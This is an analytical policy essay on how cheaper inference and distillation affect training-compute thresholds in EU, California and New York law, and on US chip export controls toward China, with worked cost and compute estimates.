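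Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens. They also generally plateaued at larger numbers of tokens, except on the long-document test. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent change in how much each extra token helped.

His results count against the strongest version of Ord's argument, in which extra inference raises a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 model on a wide range of tasks. They are much weaker evidence about tasks whose answers are easy to check, because the analysis covers single runs. It doesn't cover repeated attempts with a program picking the best result, the technique with the widest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's study. An attacker looking for flaws in software can often check whether an attempt worked, so they may gain more from extra inference than these benchmarks suggest.

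### What changes when inference gets cheaper

A general fall in the price of inference can make it affordable to use more inference in place of training compute, but it does not change how much more is needed. If a smaller model needs 14 times as much inference as a larger one to perform equally well, it still needs 14 times as much when inference becomes cheaper for both.

Suppose a model above a threshold completes a task for $30, and a smaller model below it can do the same task with 14 times as much inference, for $420. After a 13-fold fall in prices, the task costs $2.30 on the larger model and $32 on the smaller one. An ordinary customer would still choose the larger model. But someone who is banned by its provider, or who wants to avoid the provider's safeguards, can now do the task on the smaller model for about what it used to cost on the larger one.

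The earlier formula for how long a fall from $3,000 to $30 would take also gives the time needed to absorb this extra cost. The table uses the same two annual rates as before, 13-fold for the market as a whole and threefold for better algorithms alone.

| Extra inference | Basis | Years at 13-fold a year | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | GPQA Diamond, adjusted for model size | 0.6 | 1.4 |
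| 14-fold | GPQA Diamond, token counts | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 25-fold | Ruiloba Portilla's stated 1.4 orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 100-fold | Upper estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson for a tenfold saving in training | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 10,000-fold | Ord's example | 3.6 | 8.4 |

For a tenfold difference in training compute, the recent test therefore implies a delay of about one to three years before the smaller model can do the task at the larger model's original price. Anyone willing to pay the higher price does not have to wait. For a few valuable tasks, such as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI described, a well-funded criminal group could still afford a 14-fold increase in cost.

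Some savings help large and small models unequally. A smaller model that reasons for longer has a larger key-value cache to store and read, so compressing the cache may reduce its costs more. Batching favours a company that serves many customers over an attacker with one machine. These differences could move the exchange rate in either direction, and none of these studies measures them.

If a model's performance plateaus before it can do a dangerous task, cheaper tokens won't enable it to do that task. The dates in the table therefore apply only to tasks the smaller model can do with enough inference, and the only way to identify those tasks is to test the model with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. But that requirement helps only if the law covers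 the model.

Extra inference also takes time. Ord's factor of 10,000 would turn a 1,000-token answer into 10 million tokens, which would take a laptop more than two days to generate. Many copies of a model can make separate attempts at once, but a single chain of reasoning has to be generated step by step.

### How well a threshold works as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds treat training compute as a first filter, not a precise measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it is the best filter available because it broadly tracks capability and an outsider can check it after training. In their view, a high figure should lead to notification and closer examination, which should then determine the safeguards a developer needs. Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, recommend a mechanism for updating the threshold.

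Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also thought supporters overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

Recent evidence supports Heim and Koessler on how models compare at a given time. Models with more training compute tend to do better however many tokens they use, so a high threshold still identifies most of the developers advancing the frontier. Hooker's objection is stronger against a threshold that stays fixed for years. V3 and Llama 3.1 came out only months apart and performed about equally well, but V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute. On GPQA Diamond, using 14 times as many tokens closed a gap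 of about that size, whereas V3 closed it without extra inference. Better training is therefore at least as serious a problem for fixed thresholds as inference scaling, and their effects can add up.

For a first filter, covering a low-risk model is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one. If the EU threshold covers an ageing model that poses little risk, the provider has to do some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but if it misses a dangerous model, nobody may examine that model at all. Bertuzzi's account of crowding above the threshold might suggest raising it, which would cover fewer low-risk models but miss more of the dangerous ones.

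Training-compute thresholds never covered some dangerous models, because specialised models can take so little compute to train that no practical threshold would include them. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, which researchers repurposed to look for the most toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

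In its findings for SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Until the legislature acts, the law does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. New York's law has the same threshold.

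The EU can act sooner, since the Commission may designate a model based on its capabilities. But the Commission first has to learn what the model can do. Below 10^25 FLOP, a provider has no simple numerical threshold for when it must notify the Commission, so officials may have to rely on their own tests or on an alert from the scientific panel that advises them.

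## What happens when cheap inference is used to train new models?

Developers can also use extra inference before they release a model. They have an existing model write a large number of answers, select the good ones and train the next model on them. The new model can then give better answers without reasoning for longer, so its users benefit from inference the developer has already run. Laws based on training compute cover this inference only if they count it as training.

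### Why training now needs so much inference

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at each problem and learns from their scores. Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as proofs, programs and worked solutions, and add the best of it to another model's training text. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, and that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1.

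Good training text is scarce. According to Ord, the internet still holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but too little of it is high quality. A model that reasons longer can write better text, especially where software can check the result. For essays, a developer could have a model write many drafts, edit them and grade them, but the selection would be only as good as the model's judgement.

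When software can check the answers, the average cost of a correct one is easy to estimate:

- compute per correct answer ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model solves a problem on 1 per cent of attempts and writes 5,000 tokens each time. Generating a correct answer then takes 7 × 10^16 FLOP on average, while training the same model on that answer once takes only 2.1 × 10^15. A model with 7 billion active parameters and the same success rate would produce ten times as many correct answers with the same compute. Batching and 4-bit weights reduce the cost of each answer, but not the number of FLOP needed to generate it.

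Ord thinks little would change for governance if developers only added synthetic text to a larger pre-training run, because training compute would rise again and thresholds would work as before. He is more concerned about a process in which each model helps to train a better one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

This process is called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra inference to get better results from a model, and distillation here means training a model to produce those results without the extra inference. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go:

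1. The program starts with a neural network that looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. At first its parameters are random, so its suggestions are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations. It calls the network thousands of times to choose which lines to explore and to judge the positions they lead to. The move it settles on is usually better than the network's first suggestion.
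3. Two copies of the program play 25,000 games against each other in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The network can now suggest better moves in a single pass.
5. The program repeats the search with the improved network, which leads to still better moves and a new set of games to learn from.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates as about 1,160 rounds.

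The final program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, so training had taken it from random moves to professional-level play. But by the standard Elo formula, it would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. So distillation captured only part of the benefit of the extra inference.

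A narrow definition of training can also leave out most of the compute used in this process. Training the network on one position takes about as much compute as three forward passes. If the search runs the network 1,000 times per move and the program trains on each position once, generating the games takes more than 99 per cent of the compute. An authority that counted only the training step would understate the total by a factor of more than 300.

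### Evidence from language models

For a language model, amplification could mean reasoning at length or making many attempts. The developer would then train a successor to reach the same answers with little reasoning, and repeat the process. Each step works to some extent on its own, since longer reasoning raises scores up to a point and small models can learn from the outputs of large ones. It is uncertain whether many rounds would keep producing gains, as they did in Go.

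Ord lists several ways the process could fail. Progress might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model or take too long, or the process might work only in subjects such as mathematics and coding. He wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen an AI company use it successfully for language models, and took this as a reason for doubt.

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla found that the preconditions for repeatedly training new models on the output of earlier ones were in place. Developers were training models that were small for their training compute, and the cost of running them was falling quickly, so long reasoning examples had become much cheaper to produce. But his data could not show whether any company was doing this, because a company that only wanted to serve many customers would also build small, cheap models.

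His finding that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens is equally ambiguous, because repeated distillation, better data or larger training runs would all have that effect. A clearer test would measure whether scores without long reasoning kept rising across successive models of the same size, each trained on the previous one's amplified answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning already resembles part of the loop. The model makes many attempts, and training shifts it towards the successful ones, which gives it a better starting point for the next batch. However, developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length, whereas distillation, as used in AlphaGo Zero, is meant to make the extra inference unnecessary. The success of reasoning models is therefore weak evidence that the full loop works.

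If the loop works, a company could improve its best model many times without releasing it. Ord warns that outsiders might not know how capable the leading models were, because the EU's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow this gap by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. It is unclear whether writing the training data for a public model would qualify. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

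### Which operations the laws count

The EU and California define training compute differently. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The definition in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

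| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded text | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the model whose outputs the new model learns from | Not counted | Not mentioned |
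| Training a separate model to score answers | Not counted | Not mentioned |

The European Commission counts every operation equally toward training compute, whatever its precision, so using a 4-bit model to generate synthetic data does not lower the total. It exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. On a literal reading, a developer could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

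The EU rules treat copying a model's parameters differently from copying its behaviour. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer who starts with V3's published parameters has to count that compute towards the new model's total, and would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after another 6.7 × 10^24. If the developer instead trains a new model on V3's answers, V3's training compute doesn't count, but the compute used to generate the answers does if the answers are private.

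A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For V3, that threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently reach this level, but expects more to reach it as developers use more compute to modify models.

The rules are less clear when a company distils its own model. The guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and the law firm DLA Piper takes this to mean that distilled versions are judged by the original's compute (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Yet the guidelines also exempt the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Officials may have to decide case by case whether a small model is a version of the large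 one or a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

California's definition leaves more room for argument. A developer could claim that generating synthetic data is separate from training. The state could reply that the definition lists what the total "shall include", and that this list need not be complete. California's duties also apply only to developers that have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so a company that slightly modifies another company's frontier model would probably not be covered.

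Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's provision on distilled models, since removed, applied only if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed in the European Commission's example, $5 million buys about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### Counting a small model four ways

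Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which were generated by a 70-billion-parameter teacher model. The developer kept a tenth of the teacher's output, so the teacher generated 50 trillion tokens in total. Training the teacher took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6.3 × 10^23 |
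| The above, plus writing the text it learned from | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the discarded text | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The largest total is 22 times the smallest. The EU figure is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the synthetic text is private, which is just below the threshold, and 6.3 × 10^23 if the text is public. With a 100-billion-parameter teacher and private text, the EU figure would rise to about 1.06 × 10^25, and the law would presume that the small model posed systemic risk. In California, the model would be below the threshold under all four methods.

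The EU figure is also hard to calculate if the teacher belongs to another company. The developer may not know how many parameters the teacher uses per token or how many hidden reasoning tokens it generated. A guess at the size of a closed model could easily fall outside the European Commission's 30 per cent margin of error.

Most of the money in this example goes on inference. At $0.52 per million tokens, the figure calculated earlier for DeepSeek's service, generating 50 trillion tokens would cost $26 million. Training the small model would cost about $0.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the price of inference fell by two-thirds each year, generating the tokens would cost about $9 million after one year and $3 million after two.

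The counted compute would fall only if the savings came from using fewer operations. If a 7-billion-parameter teacher model could generate equally good text, the EU figure would drop from 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP without making the finished model worse. Accurately counting the compute used to generate data therefore prevents some evasion, but it doesn't keep a fixed threshold from going out of date.

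### The dispute over Chinese use of American models

Distillation from another company's model has become a diplomatic issue. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic have restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competing models.

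Reuters examined distillation in November in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, published by NDTV. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from research into mainstream industrial use. The Chinese government was encouraging it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. A former Alibaba engineer explained that a team could pay for an expensive answer once and then use it repeatedly in training.

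In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest level at which the EU guidelines would treat a company that modifies a model as its provider. Distillation on this scale falls below compute thresholds, whether or not they include the compute used to generate the answers.

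Price is not much of an obstacle either. GPT-5.6 Luna's reduced price is $1.20 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens cost $1,200. More capable models cost more, but a developer who wants examples of one skill may need far fewer tokens.

American and Chinese officials discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. According to NDTV, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

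An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without outputs from American models and compare the results, but neither account is based on such a test.

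The technical evidence fits the second account better, at least for efficiency. A company cannot obtain designs like DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models and compressed caches just by collecting another model's answers. DeepSeek also needed a lot of its own compute to train V3. NDTV reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. This evidence is less informative about reasoning skills, which a developer may be able to improve with a fairly small set of good examples. Distillation could therefore matter more for reasoning than for the model as a whole.

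The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere. A developer that could repeatedly amplify and distil its own models would depend less on an American teacher model, but it would need enough chips to generate and check the answers itself.

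## Does cheaper inference weaken chip export controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has mostly set its limits by how fast a chip does arithmetic. Inference often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory, so a chip that complies with the limits can still be good at running models. Such a chip can also help with training, because a developer that trains new models on its own models' answers needs chips to generate those answers as well as to train on them. Better algorithms also let every chip do more, including those China already has.

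### What the controls measure

The first rules, in 2022, combined a limit on arithmetic with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year later BIS dropped the limit on links and adopted two other measures, in rules that took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023):

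- total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation
- performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Because the formula multiplies operations by the number of bits, a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision has the same TPP. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many small chips.

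Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Neither tier took account of memory. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* began to fill that gap by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most AI chips.

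### A chip built for the rules

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are both just below the second tier. But it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 4.0 TB | 3.35 TB | 4.8 TB |
| Top speed for one user, 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits | 57 tokens a second | 48 | 69 |
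| Simultaneous requests at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 37 | 295 | 206 |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity, but it can write an answer for a single user about a fifth faster. The last row shows where that advantage ends. At 8 bits per parameter, the chip does two operations per request in the batch for each byte it reads. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 requests, while an H100 could in principle handle 295. (These figures leave out the key-value cache and assume that all the requests fit in memory.) The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at training and at reading long prompts.

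Efficiency gains therefore don't all favour a chip like the H20. Quantisation helps it a lot, but speculative decoding needs spare arithmetic capacity, and the H20 has little. Smaller caches make room for bigger batches, which bring the chip to its arithmetic limit sooner.

In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip with the same memory or link bandwidth, so the government had in effect started to regulate inference. In July the government reversed course and said it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the sales were needed to get China to resume shipments of critical materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production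 Ramp*. The reversal came too late for that quarter, in which Nvidia sold no H20s in China and its total H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The H200 can do 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. Within eight months the government went from blocking a chip that was good only at inference to agreeing to allow sales of one good at both inference and training.

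### The rules in force in late 2026

On 15 January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

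The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H20 may fail this test because Nvidia made it for China. Even if it passed, its quota would be half of a very small number of American sales. The H20 may therefore now be harder to export than the stronger chip.

A second change is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they may not import. BIS announced this rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, in its *News and Updates* (2026), and it took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres already providing such access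 have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also extends the general licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. That requirement already applied to about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a small cluster for training a frontier model, but a fairly large one for inference. DeepSeek's whole public service ran on about 1,800 H800s in February 2025, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. A Chinese company could rent two-fifths of that capacity without triggering the rule, enough to generate about 70 billion tokens a day with the methods used then. If algorithms have improved threefold a year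 since, the same 750 chips can now do nearly three times as much work as DeepSeek's entire service did, at the same quality. At that rate, BIS would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold the permitted amount of inference constant.

### The argument after DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, convinced many people that export controls had failed. Sanderson and colleagues give figures of 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3 and 30.8 million for the similarly capable Llama 3.1. On this view, if better methods let a Chinese company train a model with an eleventh of the chip-hours, a policy that leaves it with a tenth of the chips has achieved nothing.

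Sanderson and colleagues reach the milder conclusion that hardware controls may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it. They acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures, and cite its chief executive, who said the company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money. The H800s are also weak evidence that the controls failed, because Nvidia could sell them legally until the October 2023 rules closed that gap. V3 is therefore better evidence about the loophole in the first set of rules than about the second set.

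Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He saw V3 as roughly in line with a long-running fall in costs. He argued that companies spend such savings on bigger training runs because a smarter model is worth so much. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the paper by Pilz and colleagues, made a similar point about DeepSeek, arguing that an efficiency gain multiplies the value of every chip, so whoever has more chips gains more. His argument applies that paper's performance effect to countries.

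Suppose one country has 14 units of computing power and another has one. If both adopt a method that triples what a chip can do, they have the equivalent of 42 units and 3 units. The ratio is still 14 to 1, but the difference has grown from 13 units to 39. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies can adopt them within months.

Some methods may even increase the advantage of the side with more chips. Sanderson and colleagues tested several on small language models of two sizes. The techniques they class as useful at any scale gave a combined compute saving of up to 3.5-fold. Those they expected to help only with a lot of computing power made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. If the most important future discoveries are of this second kind, the side with fewer chips will benefit less from them. However, the experiments were tiny compared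 with real training runs. DeepSeek's V3 also relies on mixture-of-experts, a method from the second group, so the company evidently had enough chips to benefit.

I think the two camps are mostly talking about different goals.

Efficiency gains eventually defeat export controls if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a given capability, such as finding software flaws at a certain level of skill, because that capability requires fewer and fewer chips. They have little net effect if the aim is to stay ahead of China, which is the aim BIS gives in its January rule, where it uses the phrase "technological superiority" for the American position it wants to maintain.

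### From a ratio of chips to a delay

The formula used earlier for prices can also convert a gap in computing power into time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they make up a 14-fold gap in log(14) ÷ log(3), or 2.4 years. The wider range of estimates for algorithmic progress, from twofold to sixfold a year, gives 3.8 to 1.5 years. After that time, the weaker side can do what the stronger side can do today, but it has caught up only if the stronger side has added no chips and adopted no new methods in the meantime.

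The 14-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's comparison of two data centres in November 2026. They are Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, among the largest in China, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove and so how much power the site could use, and then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. The site's substation and backup generators gave two rough checks on the power figure.

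Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts other chips as H100s according to their arithmetic speed. The world's largest data centre had about that capacity in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders, so Horinger is two years behind the record. The record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about 75 per cent in 18 months, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The record would grow almost sixfold in the same period if its recent trend continued.

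But Horinger and Colossus 2 are single sites, and the size of a site matters most for very large training runs, which work best with all their chips close together. Inference can be spread over dozens of smaller sites, so national totals are a better guide to it, though they are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on a count of chip shipments, smuggling and rented capacity, and at 2.8 million based on the work Chinese companies do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure assumes that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any time. ChinaTalk's own range for that share is 10 to 30 per cent, which would give a total anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

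ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a higher estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute puts China's total at 4.6 million, including a million that Chinese companies rent abroad, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. It also estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training. Other comparisons give smaller gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a global dataset and China 15 per cent. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis figures that put the power capacity of all data centres at 56 gigawatts in the United States and 24 in China. The gap is larger in forecast chip production, where Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million.

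| What is compared | Ratio | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of data centres, US and China | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| AI supercomputers in a 2025 dataset, US and China | 5 | 1.5 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 2.4 |
| Training compute, US and China | 16 | 2.5 |
| Chips produced in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 26 | 3.0 |

The first row overstates China's position, because its chips get less computing out of each watt. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are 2.5 times as efficient. The last row overstates the American lead, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also has imported chips and other domestic suppliers.

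The actual lag between American and Chinese models is much shorter than 2.5 years. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 6.5 months. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports the institute's analysis that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation from American models cuts this lead in half. The 13 months are shorter than the 2.5 years in the table because Chinese developers are adding chips as well as improving their methods. The computing power behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If training methods also improve threefold a year, the combined growth is 12.3-fold a year, and closing a 16-fold gap takes about 13 months.

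The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of particular policies. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to rent foreign capacity equivalent to 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. If the November rule cut off all of it, China's total would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million, and algorithms improving threefold a year would make up the loss in about four months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, this would exceed what China could produce for itself until at least 2028. Added to China's present 4.6 million, those chips would be equivalent to between five and six months of algorithmic progress. These are modest amounts of time, but the side that loses them stays that far behind for as long as the difference in chips lasts.

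### Chinese chips are better suited to inference

Chinese companies can also avoid the controls by using domestic chips, and inference is the easiest place to start. In 2025 DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis, and its attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, largely because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. A company that moves its inference to Huawei chips can use its scarce Nvidia chips for training.

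Huawei has adapted to a shortage of HBM by making two versions of its Ascend 950. One processes prompts and uses cheap, fairly slow memory, while the other, the 950DT, generates answers and uses the scarce HBM. The 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, the same as the H20, and over three times the H20's arithmetic performance. Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming that they sell for $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. The B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT may therefore be nearly as good a buy for generating tokens for a few users at a time, although Nvidia's better software probably gives the B300 an advantage that the specifications don't include.

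The gap in total production is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 750,000 chips with 1.6 terabytes a second each, 430,000 older chips with 3.2, and 320,000 950DT chips with 4. That adds up to about 3.9 million terabytes a second. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips had the B300's 8 terabytes a second, their total would be 47 million, or 12 times Huawei's, compared with 26 times for arithmetic. The true bandwidth ratio is probably higher than 12, because some of Nvidia's chips are newer and faster than the B300.

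Huawei's main constraint is memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. For inference, controls on separately sold memory and the machines that make it may therefore matter more than limits on finished chips. An H20 ban looks less useful now that Huawei can make a better inference chip, though it can't yet make many.

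Even a small supply of chips may meet much of China's demand for inference. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that all of China's inference would need about 430,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. ChinaTalk calls its method imprecise, and demand has been growing fast. Still, export controls seem unlikely to stop China from serving ordinary chatbots and business software. They are more likely to limit how much reasoning models can do on each task and how many agents can run at once.

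### Does cheaper inference reduce the demand for chips?

Amodei's reply assumes that there is always a good use for more computing power. Whether that holds for inference depends on how strongly use responds to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity sold for each 1 per cent fall in price. For large changes it is easier to use logarithms:

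- elasticity = log(growth in quantity) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price)

If the elasticity is above 1, total spending rises when the price falls. Below 1, spending falls. The same dividing line applies to chips. If an algorithm cuts the computing needed per token by some factor, and the price falls by as much, then:

- change in total computing = (efficiency gain)^(elasticity − 1)

With a threefold gain and an elasticity of 1.2, demand for computing rises by a quarter. At 0.8 it falls by a fifth.

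The most dramatic figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026), written by OpenRouter's head of insights, reports that the marketplace handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week by late September 2026. Over the same period, the average price paid fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens. Tokens grew about 330-fold and spending about 60-fold. Putting these changes into the formula gives 3.4, but that isn't a true elasticity, because most of the growth may have had other causes. Models improved, AI agents came into use, and customers who used to buy elsewhere may have moved to OpenRouter.

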